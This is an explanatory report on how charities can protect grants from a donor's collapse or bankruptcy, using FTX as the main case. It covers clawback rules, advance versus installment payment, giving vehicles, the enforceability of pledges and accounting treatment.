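The general rule makes most sense for lenders and sellers. If a company repays a $100,000 loan shortly before bankruptcy and the estate takes the payment back, the company owes the loan again, so the lender can claim alongside the other creditors. A gift doesn't repay a debt, so there is no debt to restore when the estate takes the gift back.

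The Ninth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re Walldesign, Inc* (2018) shows that a recipient forced to return a payment may have no claim against the bankrupt payer. Walldesign's owner used a company check for $5,928.66 to buy French oak barrels for his family's vineyard. After Walldesign went bankrupt, the seller had to return the money and filed a claim for the same amount. The panel upheld the decision to reject the claim because the barrels had gone to the vineyard and the company had received nothing. It quoted an earlier New York decision that in such a case "there is nothing to reinstate". A charity that gave nothing to anyone in exchange for its grant would have an even weaker claim than the seller, which had at least delivered the barrels.

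The ruling isn't binding precedent, and FTX's bankruptcy is in Delaware, outside the Ninth Circuit. But the panel relied on New York cases and a leading bankruptcy treatise, and its reasoning applies directly to gifts. A grantee that returns money would be unwise to budget for getting any of it back.

A charity that kept its own money on the exchange may have a separate claim as a customer, but section 502(d) prevents it from collecting on that claim until it has repaid any grant it owes the estate. The same rule could affect a grantee that had received one installment from a bankrupt donor and wanted to claim the rest. If the estate could recover the first installment, the grantee would have to return it before collecting anything on the others.

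### If the donor was solvent

A grantee is much safer if its donor earned the money honestly and was solvent when it gave. A later fall in the donor's wealth doesn't by itself allow anyone to undo the gift, even if the donor goes bankrupt within two years. The estate would have to prove that the donor intended to defraud creditors, or that the donor was insolvent or in one of the other financial conditions the statute lists when it made the gift.

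For example, a donor with $100 million of shares and $20 million of debts gives $30 million of the shares to a charity, keeping $70 million. A year later the share price falls by 90%, leaving the donor with shares worth $7 million, and the donor files for bankruptcy. The charity can normally keep the gift, because the donor's remaining shares easily covered the debts on the day of giving. Any shares the charity hasn't sold will also have lost 90% of their value because of the fall in price.

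The result could be different if the donor had borrowed $80 million against the shares. The same $30 million gift would then make the donor insolvent, leaving $70 million of assets to cover $80 million of debts. The charity would need the 1998 exception, and the gift would fall within the 15% limit only if the donor's income that year was at least $200 million.

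## Does paying several years in advance protect a grantee?

An advance payment protects a grantee well if an honest donor later loses money, but much less if the donor was spending stolen money, because the grantee may have to give the advance back.

In the earlier example, a donor awards $3 million over three years and collapses at the end of month 10. By then the grantee has spent about $833,000. Under an instalment grant it has received $1 million, so it has about $167,000 left, enough for two months, and would have to plan layoffs immediately. If the donor paid the full grant in advance, the grantee has about $2.17 million left, enough for the remaining 26 months. It could then finish the project without finding another donor, provided the original donor was solvent when it paid.

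If the donor was running a fraud, the sum open to clawback is $3 million under an advance, compared with $1 million under installments. But the grantee still has the extra $2 million, so if it stops spending on the day of the collapse and later has to repay everything, it is short by the same $833,000 either way. Each month it keeps working after the collapse adds $83,000 to the shortfall, and a grantee that finished the project could face a demand for $3 million with nothing left to pay it. A larger grant is also more likely to attract a demand, since FTX's lawyers started with the largest gifts.

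The comparison depends on when the collapse happens. The last two columns of this table count payments made within the two-year federal lookback period, assuming the donor files for bankruptcy immediately after the collapse.

| Collapse at end of | Cash left, installments | Cash left, advance | Open to clawback, installments | Open to clawback, advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 10 | $167,000 | $2.17 million | $1 million | $3 million |
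| Month 18 | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Month 30 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $0 |

An advance helps the grantee most early in the grant. By the time the last installment would have been paid, the grantee has received the same amount under either schedule. But an old advance can be safer from clawback than a series of newer installments. By month 30, the whole $3 million advance is outside the federal clawback period, although state law may still allow clawback.

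### ProPublica's $5 million grant

In February 2022 the Bankman-Fried family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, announced a $5 million grant to ProPublica for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity, to be paid over three years. ProPublica planned to hire seven people, including three reporters and an editor, and to advertise the jobs within weeks (ProPublica, 2022). The foundation made a first payment of $1.6 million, about a third of the total.

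ProPublica suspended the grant on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO* (2022). Its leaders told staff that the remaining two-thirds of the grant was on hold while the foundation assessed its finances and asked other funders to take over some of its grants. In December, after prosecutors had charged Bankman-Fried, ProPublica decided to return the $1.6 million and ended its relationship with the foundation, which canceled the remaining two payments. Axios' *Scoop* (2022) reported that ProPublica would keep the $1.6 million in a separate account until a bankruptcy judge or another authority decided who should receive it. ProPublica agreed to return the money to FTX's estate in November 2023, a year after the collapse.

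ProPublica said it would continue the investigations and pay for them from other resources. It had more than 130 journalists, so it could absorb the cost of a team of seven more easily than a small organization could. The Intercept, another newsroom, had received only $500,000 of a $4 million grant from the same foundation. It told supporters that the loss had left "a significant hole in our budget".

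An advance would probably not have helped ProPublica. ProPublica would have held more of Bankman-Fried's money in November 2022, but its leaders thought it wrong to keep funds that might have come from fraud, so they would presumably have returned the extra money too. If Bankman-Fried had been honest and lost his fortune, the same advance could have paid the team for all three years.

### How common is it, and what does it do for grantees?

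Surveys generally record how long grants last, not when funders pay them, so nobody seems to know how common advance payment is. The best evidence on long grants comes from the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), an American nonprofit that surveys funders and grantees. *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020) found that 57% of the grants it examined from the ten years before the COVID-19 pandemic ran for at least two years, but only 12.4% both ran that long and let the grantee decide how to use the money.

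Among nonprofit leaders who had received these long, flexible grants, 66% mentioned that the money helped them plan, and 26% mentioned that it helped them hire, keep or train staff. One said that with only 12 months of guaranteed funding, their organization sometimes offered temporary jobs because it couldn't be sure the work would continue. These benefits come partly from the length of the promise, so a grantee that trusts its donor can get some of them even if the money arrives in installments.

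Installments can leave a grantee short of cash even when the donor is financially healthy. In *Cross-post*, Bretting, Jordan and Walker describe a grantee of the Claneil Foundation that asked for its yearly payment a couple of months early because it couldn't cover one month's expenses.

MacKenzie Scott's giving is the closest thing to a large test of paying up front. She has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations. The typical gift is about $5 million, with no restrictions on how or when the recipient spends it. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), CEP's final study of these gifts, surveyed 813 recipients and compared tax filings from about 1,000 with those of similar nonprofits. It doesn't give Scott's payment schedule, but the recipients' large unspent balances suggest that they generally got the money at the start.

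Most recipients spent their gifts gradually. Organizations that received a gift in 2020 had typically spent 60% of it by mid-2024, and those with gifts from 2022 had spent 30%. Only 15% of all recipients had spent everything. Two years after the gift, the typical recipient's cash reserves could cover twice as many months of expenses as the comparison group's. Of the 477 recipients that had hired staff with the money, 97% had kept those positions or added more.

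Several facts make these results slightly less convincing. Scott chose organizations with stable finances and good track records, while the comparison group matched them only on budget, field and sources of revenue. CEP itself received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the study. Recipients' yearly expenses also grew by nearly 50% in two years, against about 25% for the comparison group, so the same reserves would now last them less time. Larger reserves still let a grantee operate for longer at any given level of spending, and the study at least makes it hard to argue that most nonprofits waste money they receive early.

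Multi-year grants have become more common, but funders tend to withdraw them when grantees need them most. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations (GEO), a network of funders, wrote in a 2014 study that multi-year support became nearly impossible to find after the 2008 financial crisis. The share of funders offering any multi-year grants rose from 70% in 2011 to 87% in 2025, according to GEO's *Flexible, Reliable Funding*. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *A Sector in Crisis* (2026) reports that 28% of about 220 foundations had increased their multi-year grants in 2025 and another 25% were considering it.

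A grantee that loses a donor now may also need more time to replace it. Grundhoefer, Smith Arrillaga and Buteau (2026) surveyed 380 American nonprofits in February for *State of Nonprofits 2026*. Of these, 57% had found it harder to get foundation grants since January 2025, and 39% had run a deficit in their latest financial year, up from 22% in 2022.

### Why many funders prefer installments

Installments let a funder check results before it pays again, and keep the rest of the money if the grantee hires the wrong people or the research fails. Darren Walker, who ran the Ford Foundation until 2025, recalled that its program officers disliked unrestricted grants because making them meant giving up oversight and control. When Buteau and colleagues asked nonprofit leaders why foundations make so few long, flexible grants, the most common answer was that funders don't trust grantees and want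 to keep control.

A funder that pays in advance loses some control, but it can still restrict the money to a project, ask for yearly reports and refuse to renew the grant. It can also reserve the right to recover money if the grantee misuses it, which covers theft and spending outside the agreed purpose. But a clause that lets the funder demand a refund whenever it is dissatisfied would undo much of the protection that advance payment gives, because a bankrupt donor's estate can normally use the donor's rights under a contract. The estate might then demand the unspent money back even if the original payment was sound.

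Funders also want freedom to change their priorities. The chief executives surveyed by Buteau and colleagues most often thought single-year grants were better for responding to new opportunities, and one didn't want to "tie the hands of future boards". But a funder can change direction without abandoning existing grants. Ford spent a decade giving social justice groups five-year grants through a $2 billion program called BUILD, then ended the program as a new president arrived. It is still paying what it promised, and Root (2025) reports in *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over — but its influence isn't* that $130 million remained. Ford has $17.5 billion in assets, so its grantees could rely on installments much more safely than the grantees of a donor with one volatile holding.

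Taking money out of investments early also has a cost. In the $3 million example, an advance moves $1 million forward by one year and another $1 million by two. If the donor could have earned 7% a year on that money and the grantee earns 4% on safe assets, their combined loss is about $90,000, or 3% of the grant. That seems a low price for 24 extra months of runway at month 10. A donor that expects its assets to double will see the cost as much higher, but such assets are often the most likely to collapse.

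Smith Arrillaga and colleagues asked foundation leaders who wanted to give more grants that were large, long-term and unrestricted why they hadn't, and 24% said that committing money in advance could create a financial risk for their foundations. An installment plan that depends on the funder's future wealth shifts this risk to the grantee, which usually has less money and fewer ways to prepare for a shortfall.

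The last objection is that grantees will spend a large sum carelessly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025) cites Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit that received $25 million from Scott and Steve Ballmer between 2020 and 2022 and failed two years later. In CEP's survey, 62% of foundation leaders said one of the main drawbacks of Scott's approach was a "funding cliff", when a large gift runs out and leaves costs the grantee can't cover. Only 7% of recipients expected a lot of difficulty covering such costs, although another 21% expected some. Recipients know their own budgets better than foundation leaders do, but their answers probably understate the problem because organizations that have closed don't answer surveys.

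A grantee can reduce this risk by treating the advance as three separate yearly budgets. The National Employment Law Project received $12 million over five years from Ford's BUILD program, more than its annual budget. Ford's staff prepared it from the start for the support to end, and it used consultants to test its budget against different scenarios.

A donor that won't pay everything at the start could keep its payments one year ahead of the grantee's spending. In the example, it would pay $2 million on the first day and the last $1 million at month 12. At month 10, the grantee would have about $1.17 million, enough for 14 months. The donor would have a year to judge the work before making the final payment.

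### How an advance counts toward a foundation's yearly payout

A private foundation in the United States must distribute roughly 5% of the value of its investments each year. The IRS explains that a grant counts toward this minimum when the foundation pays it. A foundation that pays a three-year grant in installments therefore counts each installment in the year it pays it, while one that pays in advance can count the full amount in the first year.

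If the advance takes the foundation above its minimum distribution for the year, the foundation can use the excess to reduce its minimum in the next five years, according to The Tax Adviser. Suppose a foundation has $20 million in investments and so must distribute about $1 million a year. It pays a $3 million advance and makes no other grants. The first $1 million meets that year's requirement, and the other $2 million covers the next two years. Its later minimums would also be slightly lower, because it would own less.

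The excess expires if the foundation doesn't use it within five years, and the foundation can't renew it by making more grants, according to the IRS's *Refreshing expiring distribution carryovers of private foundations*. The expiry matters little to a foundation that regularly gives more than the minimum, as over half of the endowed funders in GEO's survey do.

The rules are stricter when the foundation or people closely tied to it control the grantee. According to the Council on Foundations' *What Counts as a Qualifying Distribution?*, such a grant counts as a qualifying distribution only if the grantee spends the money by the end of the year after the one in which it was received. A three-year advance would usually fail that test. A donor who sets up a charity and controls its board may therefore have a tax reason to pay in installments, even though the charity would be safer with all the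 money up front.

Foundations can sometimes count money they have set aside but not yet paid toward their required annual payout. They generally need the IRS's approval in advance and must show that paying over several years serves the project better. Frank Rimerman's *Private Foundation*, a guide from an accounting firm, notes that foundations rarely do this and gives constructing a building as a typical case. Paying a research group's salaries for three years would be harder to justify, since the foundation could pay the grant now.

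### Where the grantee should keep the money

An advance protects a grantee only if its value doesn't fall with the donor's assets. Suppose the grantee in the example receives its $3 million in stock of the donor's company and sells only enough each month to pay its bills. If the stock holds its value until month 10 and then falls by 90%, the remaining $2.17 million becomes $217,000. That covers less than three months of spending, so the grantee is hardly better off than it would have been with installments.

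Keeping cash on a platform the donor runs is just as dangerous. A grantee that had left its advance in an FTX account would have lost access to the money the same week it lost its donor.

The grantee should therefore sell donated shares or cryptocurrency as soon as it can and keep the proceeds in its own name with institutions that have no tie to the donor. US deposit insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so short-term US government debt suits a sum this large better than an ordinary bank account. The grantee can buy Treasury bills that mature as its salaries and rent fall due, and keep a few months' spending in insured accounts.

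A grantee can also keep a large donor's unspent money in a separate account, as ProPublica did after the collapse. It can then see how much of its reserves came from that donor and, if the donor comes under suspicion, freeze that money without stopping payments from its other funds.

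## Does it help to move a donor's assets to an independent entity first?

An advance payment protects one grantee for the length of one grant. A donor who plans to support dozens of organizations over many years can't pay them all today, and probably hasn't chosen most of them yet. But the donor can irrevocably transfer the money now to an entity that will make the grants later, as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have done with part of their fortune.

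Moving assets to an independent entity first protects future grants well if the donor is solvent at the time and the entity soon sells what it receives, but much less if the entity keeps the donor's shares. The transfer also gives a particular grantee no assurance until the entity itself promises it a grant.

### Four tests for a giving vehicle

A giving vehicle is any legal body or account through which a donor makes grants. A grantee can judge one by asking whether the donor still owns the assets, whether the donor can take them back, who decides on grants, and what the vehicle holds. The table lists the usual answers for the United States.

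| Vehicle | Does the donor still own the assets? | Can the donor take them back? | Who decides on grants? | What does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | No | No | Its board, which the donor may control | Often the donor's own shares, at least at first |
| Donor-advised fund | No, the sponsoring organization does | No | The sponsoring organization, which nearly always follows the donor's advice | Often diversified funds, since many sponsors sell donated shares quickly |
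| Independent public charity | No | No | A board the donor doesn't control | Whatever the board chooses, unless the gift came with restrictions |
| Irrevocable trust | No, the trustee holds them for the beneficiaries | Normally no | The trustee, within the terms of the trust | Whatever the terms allow, which may be only the donor's shares |
| Company wholly owned by the donor | Indirectly, by owning the company | Yes | The donor | Whatever the donor chooses |

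A wholly owned company, such as Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, gives grantees the least protection. The company is one of its owner's assets, so if the owner goes bankrupt, the owner's creditors can take whatever is left after the company pays its own debts.

An irrevocable trust can be as safe as a foundation, but a grantee needs to know who benefits from it. A charitable remainder trust, for example, pays income to the donor or the donor's relatives for some years and gives charity only what remains at the end. The donor's creditors may be able to take the donor's share of that income.

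A donor who controls a foundation's board can't legally spend its money on a house for themselves, but can move all future grants from AI safety to art museums. A transfer to this kind of foundation therefore protects charities in general better than it protects any one of them. An independent board can change its priorities too, but the donor's losses are less likely to make it do so.

A vehicle's legal form usually determines who owns its assets, but rarely what those assets are. The FTX Foundation apparently had little money of its own, and the Picower Foundation's endowment was invested with Madoff. A grantee can sometimes look up a vehicle's holdings. American private foundations must list their investments in public tax returns, but a sponsoring organization reports only totals for all its donor-advised funds, so a grantee has to ask what is in one donor's account.

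### What a completed transfer changes

Once the transfer is complete, a donor who has second thoughts can't take the money back. The donor's heirs and anyone who lends to the donor later normally can't reach it either.

Duke University would have had no reason to file a claim against Aubrey McClendon's estate if he had given an independent charity enough cash to cover the unpaid part of his pledge while he was clearly solvent, and if that charity had promised the money to Duke.

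A transfer also becomes safer from clawback as it ages. In the earlier example of a $3 million grant over three years, suppose the donor gave the whole sum to an independent charity two years before the grant began, and the charity pays the grantee $1 million a year. When the donor collapses and files for bankruptcy at the end of month 10 of the grant, the transfer is 34 months old and outside the two-year federal lookback period, though longer lookback periods under state law might still cover it. If the donor had paid the grantee directly, the first $1 million would have been only 10 months old.

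If the donor stole the money, putting it in a separate entity doesn't make it safe. The estate can sue the entity, and sometimes the organizations it has paid. A single large transfer is also a more attractive target than 50 small grants, and if the entity has to repay it, all 50 grantees lose their funder at once.

The entity itself should make the promise to the grantee. If only the donor has signed a pledge, the grantee's legal claim is on the donor, who has given the money away. An American private foundation generally can't pay its founder's legally binding pledge, because that would use charitable money to relieve the founder of a debt. A grant agreement signed by the foundation avoids this problem and gives the grantee a claim on the entity that has the money.

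### Only selling protects against a fall in price

An independent entity that keeps the donor's shares runs the same risk as a grantee that keeps them. Suppose the donor transfers $3 million of company shares to an independent charity on the day the grant begins, and the charity sells only enough to pay the first $1 million installment. If the price holds until month 10 and then falls by 90%, the charity has $200,000 left for the rest of the grant. If it had sold all the shares on the first day, it would still have $2 million.

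Giving the shares away before anyone sells them usually saves tax. An individual who sells them can owe up to 23.8% of the gain in federal tax. A public charity that sells them normally owes nothing, and a private foundation owes 1.39% of its gain. This leaves more of the proceeds for grants.

US tax law forces some sales but does little to make foundations diversify. A private foundation and its insiders together generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting shares, and a foundation that goes over the limit because of a gift gets at least five years to reduce its holding. A similar rule covers donor-advised funds. But a foundation could comply with all its wealth in one company if it and its insiders own only a small part of that company.

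Some entities have good reasons to keep donated shares, since the shares may rise and selling a large holding quickly can push the price down. An entity that hasn't promised any grants can wait, because it can make smaller grants if the price falls. Once it has promised grants, its grantees bear part of the risk of a fall, usually without any share of the gains.

### Vitalik Buterin's gift of Shiba Inu tokens

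The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI research, had $2.4 million at the start of 2021. That May, Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave it a huge quantity of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, wrote that someone had apparently given Buterin the tokens only days earlier.

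Buterin's gift did well on ownership and control. The tokens belonged to the Future of Life Institute, whose *Finances* page describes the gift as unconditional and states that he has no formal or informal role in the institute's decisions. But almost everything the institute owned was now in one extremely volatile asset.

The institute valued its noncash gifts for 2021 at $665.9 million, according to the tax return data in Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, but it couldn't count on selling so many tokens at that price. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, another summary of its tax returns, shows a net loss of $123.6 million on asset sales that year. If the whole loss came from the tokens, the gift was worth about $542 million after the loss, 19% less than the institute's valuation.

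The actual proceeds are harder to establish. At the end of 2021 the institute had about $78 million in cash, $335 million in investments that weren't publicly traded securities and $124 million in "other assets", which may have included unsold tokens. It doesn't seem to have published how it sold the tokens or who handled the sales. This matters because a firm that sells assets for a charity may hold the proceeds for a while and could fail before passing them on.

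The Future of Life Institute lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, or 28% of what it had at the start of the year, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. Either it still had a lot of cryptocurrency or it had bought other investments that also fell. By the end of the year, it directly held only $28,400 in digital assets.

Losses over these 20 months came to about $274 million, or 41% of the gift's face value. If the institute had promised grantees $600 million on the day the tokens arrived, it could have paid only about two-thirds of that. An organization that receives a gift like this should wait to decide how much to promise until it has sold the tokens and bought safer assets.

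Still, hundreds of millions of dollars survived, and the institute moved most of the money again. It granted $372.7 million in 2022, including $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation, a grantmaking charity separate from Lightcone Infrastructure, which FTX's estate sued. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* also lists $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organizations. Public grant lists don't account for all of the remaining $185 million or so, but a spokesperson told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of Buterin's gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets.

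The Lightcone Foundation held much safer assets than a dog-themed cryptocurrency. According to Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax data, the foundation had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, with 88% in publicly traded securities and most of the rest in private companies and hedge funds. All four of its directors also sat on the institute's board, so the transfer separated the money from the institute's operations without putting it under new control.

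The gift was still funding the institute's work several years later. In 2024 the institute received $21.05 million in donated investments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, and Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a grant of the same amount. In 2025 it received $45.2 million from Lightcone, 99% of its income for the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million that year, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Buterin could have lost his fortune at any time since 2021 without interrupting these payments.

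The institute ended 2025 with net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks at that year's rate of spending, so it depends on Lightcone's next grant. That is less worrying for the institute than it would be for most grantees because the two boards overlap, and its executive director was still on Lightcone's board in 2025.

An organization funded by the institute has less assurance. Although the institute has access to a large endowment, its accounts recorded just $43,000 in unpaid grants at the end of 2025, all due within a year. The institute may have promised more, because conditional grants don't appear in that figure until the grantee meets the conditions.

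### Tokens from FTX's early days

A charity now called Polaris Ventures received an even riskier asset. Ruairi Donnelly, one of Alameda's first employees, became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched in 2019. FTX was about to issue its own token, FTT, and offered it to early employees for 5 cents each. At Donnelly's request, FTX turned $562,000 of his salary into about 11.2 million tokens and sent them to the charity, which he had co-founded in Switzerland. These details come from ABI's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, which summarizes reporting by WSJ Pro Bankruptcy.

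FTT began trading publicly at $1 a few weeks after the employee offer, and the charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020. The total is uncertain. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reports that sales at $1 raised $150 million, but 11.2 million tokens at that price would have raised only about $11 million. The larger figure might include later sales at higher prices.

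Selling early saved the charity from losing that money when FTX and its token, FTT, collapsed in November 2022. But the charity still relied on FTX to hold money for it. It had left about $30 million in an account there, according to CryptoSlate, and the bankruptcy froze it.

FTX's estate doesn't seem to have publicly claimed the tokens or the proceeds from Polaris. A claim would probably have been difficult, because FTX sent the tokens more than two years before its bankruptcy and the estate would have had to rely on another law with a longer lookback period. Unless the claim rested on fraud, the estate would also have had to show that FTX was already in financial trouble in 2019. FTX had also received something in return, since Donnelly gave up salary for the tokens, though the estate could have replied that tokens which opened at 20 times the employee price were worth far more than the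 salary.

The link to an employee's pay also mattered in a later dispute, in which former employee Ross Rheingans-Yoo wanted $650,000 in bonus pay to go to 1Day Sooner. The FTX Recovery Trust opposed him, lost in bankruptcy court in January 2026 and then appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). An employee owed pay by a bankrupt company can be a creditor and can try to pass the recovered money on to a charity. A charity that only expected a gift from the company usually has a much weaker claim.

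### Why a donor-advised fund doesn't guarantee a grant

A donor-advised fund protects money from the donor's creditors about as well as any other completed gift to charity, but a grant due from the account may not be as safe.

Moving money into a donor-advised fund doesn't commit it to a grantee, because the account belongs to the sponsoring organization. Federal law doesn't require the fund to pay out a minimum share of its balance each year, so a donor can leave the money invested indefinitely. A private foundation does have a minimum payout, but it can meet this without paying any particular grantee.

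The donor can also change the recommendation. Suppose a donor tells a grantee to expect $1 million a year for three years from a donor-advised fund. The sponsoring organization pays the first $1 million when the donor recommends it. It normally owes the grantee nothing more until it approves another grant, and the donor may never recommend one. Some sponsoring organizations let donors schedule payments in advance, but donors can usually cancel those payments.

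Asking the donor to sign a binding pledge for the remaining $2 million may not help the grantee much if the donor intends to pay from the account, because many sponsoring organizations won't knowingly use an account to settle a donor's personal debt. If the donor goes bankrupt, the grantee's claim is against someone who can't pay, even though the account still has plenty of money.

Donors are also especially likely to change their recommendations after losing a fortune. Imagine a donor with $5 million in a donor-advised fund who has told various charities to expect a total of $20 million, mostly from shares the donor still owns. If the shares become worthless, the account is all the donor has left to give. The donor could recommend giving each charity a quarter of what it expected, but might instead fund one favorite and give the others nothing. If prosecutors charge the donor with fraud,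 the sponsoring organization might freeze the account until it knows whether it will have to return the money.

Even an endowed charity can use a donor-advised fund. In 2022 the Lightcone Foundation gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and set up a fund there. Siviq quotes Lightcone as saying that it "closely advises and monitors" how the fund distributes the money. Legally, a grantee waiting for money from that fund still depends on a future recommendation and the sponsor's approval.

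A donor-advised fund is therefore much more useful to a grantee if the donor recommends the whole grant at the start. In the example, the sponsoring organization would pay $3 million on the first day, and it wouldn't matter if the donor later changed their mind. If the donor wants to pay yearly, the grantee should budget for the later payments as pledges, however large the account balance is.

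## Can a grant be made safe before it is paid?

A donor who wants to pay in installments can still protect the later ones by putting the money beyond the reach of its creditors. Suppose the donor in the running example has paid $1 million of a $3 million grant when it goes bankrupt at the end of month 10. How much of the remaining $2 million the grantee can collect depends on the kind of promise it holds.

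The table assumes that the donor was solvent when it made the promise, that it held any set-aside money in cash or short-term government debt, and that its estate can pay ordinary creditors 20 cents on the dollar.

| Kind of promise | What the grantee could collect of the unpaid $2 million |
|---|---|
| Revocable statement | Nothing |
| Legally binding pledge | About $400,000, probably after a long wait, or nothing if the court rejects the claim |
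| Money set aside on the donor's own books | The same as without the set-aside |
| Escrow | Up to $2 million, as the grantee meets the conditions |
| Irrevocable trust for the grantee | $2 million, on the dates in the trust |

A donor can withdraw a revocable statement at any time, even while still rich. The pledges Anthropic's founders have made of their shares are revocable.

### When US courts enforce a pledge

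State law determines whether a pledge is binding. A promise to make a gift normally isn't, because a contract needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in return. Charities rarely give donors much in return, but American judges have often found a way to enforce pledges anyway because they want to encourage giving.

Chief Judge Cardozo (1927), in *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown*, ruled that a college could collect a pledge its donor had withdrawn. Mary Yates Johnston had pledged $5,000, due 30 days after her death, for a fund in her name to educate future ministers. She paid $1,000 early, then withdrew the rest. After she died, the college sued her executor. Cardozo reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had taken on a duty to publicize the fund under her name, and that this duty was consideration. Two of the seven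 judges disagreed. Judge Kellogg wrote that Johnston had called the pledge a gift and that the court shouldn't strain to make it "not a gift, but a trade".

A grantee can also argue that it relied on the promise, for example by hiring staff. In New York, a pledge becomes binding once the charity takes on liabilities because of it, as the court held in *I. & I. Holding Corp. v. Gainsburg* (1938). The general rule appears in section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance*, a promise is binding if three things are true:

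- The person making it should have expected someone to act on it.
- Someone did act on it.
- Only enforcing the promise can avoid injustice.

Section 90(2) removes the second requirement for charitable pledges, so the charity doesn't have to prove that it acted on the promise.

The Restatement isn't law until a state's courts adopt it, and few have adopted section 90(2). Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, found that only New Jersey and Iowa seem to have done so without qualification. Maryland and Massachusetts still require reliance. Even under section 90(2), a charity must show that refusing to enforce the pledge would be unjust, and the easiest way is to prove that the charity relied on the money.

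Abely notes that a New Jersey court doubted that charities rely on any particular pledge when they make plans. That may be true of a university with thousands of donors, but a research group with one main funder clearly relies on that funder's pledge. Such a group should find reliance easier to prove, especially if it has kept dated records of the hires and leases it agreed to after the promise.

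The wording of the pledge also matters. According to The Florida Bar, a charity in Florida can claim an unpaid pledge from a dead donor's estate only if the document names a specific purpose, and general operating costs aren't specific enough. Unrestricted grants, which are the most useful to a grantee, are therefore the hardest to enforce there. A signed pledge card may not be enough in New York either, according to *Charitable Pledges*, a commentary by the law firm Farrell Fritz on a 2014 case.

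A careful grantee would ask for the agreement to state that the donor expects the grantee to rely on the promise when hiring people and signing leases. The grantee should also promise something specific in return, such as running a named fellowship.

### What a binding pledge is worth in bankruptcy

Two bankruptcy judges reached opposite results on similar claims. Morton Shoe, a Massachusetts company, pledged $10,000 a year to Combined Jewish Philanthropies in 1979 and 1980 and paid neither pledge. The charity used its donors' pledges to set budgets, hire staff and borrow from banks. Gabriel (1984) allowed the charity's claim for the full $20,000 in *In re Morton Shoe Co. Inc*, finding both consideration and reliance.

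Bashas', an Arizona grocery company, promised a hospital campaign $250,000 over ten years, and had paid $40,000 when it filed for bankruptcy in 2009. The hospital's foundations claimed $145,000. Marlar (2011) rejected the claim in *In re Bashas' Inc* because the foundations had given nothing in return and the hospital had finished the building in 2006 without the rest of the money. He added that the federal policy of paying ordinary creditors "trumps a charitable pledge".

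The foundations appealed and lost. The two sides then agreed to settle for $50,000, but the bankruptcy judge refused to approve the deal and said he "would not pay a nickel". Martone (2012), in *St. Joseph's Foundation et al v. Bashas' Incorporated et al*, upheld that refusal. He thought paying the pledge would be unjust to the suppliers who had provided real goods and services. A further appeal was pending at the time.

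These rulings are worrying for grantees, but the hospital had an unusually weak case on reliance. Few bankruptcy cases address the issue, and BakerHostetler's *Pledges By Debtors To Nonprofits May Not Be Enforceable After Bankruptcy* suggests that a nonprofit that had bought necessary equipment because of a pledge might do better. A grantee with staff on contracts could make a similar argument. But if other judges took the view that creditors come before charities, even strong proof of reliance might not help.

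A grantee that wins usually becomes an ordinary unsecured creditor and gets the same share of its claim as the others. In the example, the grantee would get 20% of $2 million, or $400,000, which would fund less than five months of work. It had two months of cash left when the donor collapsed, so it would probably have laid off its team long before the estate paid.

The estate may also have defenses. It could point out that the grantee hadn't met the conditions for the later payments. If the donor was insolvent when it made the pledge, the estate might be able to cancel it altogether.

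No Future Fund grantee seems to have publicly won a claim for an unpaid grant, or even to have brought one to a ruling. The closest cases were brought by people who were not grantees. *Judge Denies Charitable Donation Claim In FTX Ch. 11* (Geoghegan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a judge rejected a former FTX customer's claim for nearly $700,000, which involved money donated to FTX's charity. Ross Rheingans-Yoo had more success, but he was claiming pay rather than a gift, in the form of a bonus he wanted to give to 1Day Sooner. *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that the FTX Recovery Trust faced sanctions after opposing him.

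An accepted claim against an FTX company could have been worth a lot, since the estate expected to repay its creditors in full. But a grantee would have had to show that the company, and not just the foundation, had made the pledge, and then defend that pledge even though the company was probably insolvent when it made it.

### Why accounts make pledges look like savings

The US accounting standard for unconditional and conditional promises, ASC 958-605, can hide how exposed a grantee is to its donor. If the $3 million grant is unconditional, the grantee records nearly all of it as revenue on the first day, after a small discount for the later payments. At month 10, its accounts show net assets of about $2.17 million, made up of $167,000 in cash and $2 million in promised payments. A grantee that had received the whole grant in advance would show the same total but could spend all of it.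 When the donor collapses, the grantee still waiting for payments has to write off most of the $2 million.

If the later payments depend on milestones instead, the grantee's accounts show only the $167,000. The grantee looks much poorer, although its chance of being paid may be nearly the same. A conditional promise can still legally bind the donor to pay once the grantee meets the condition.

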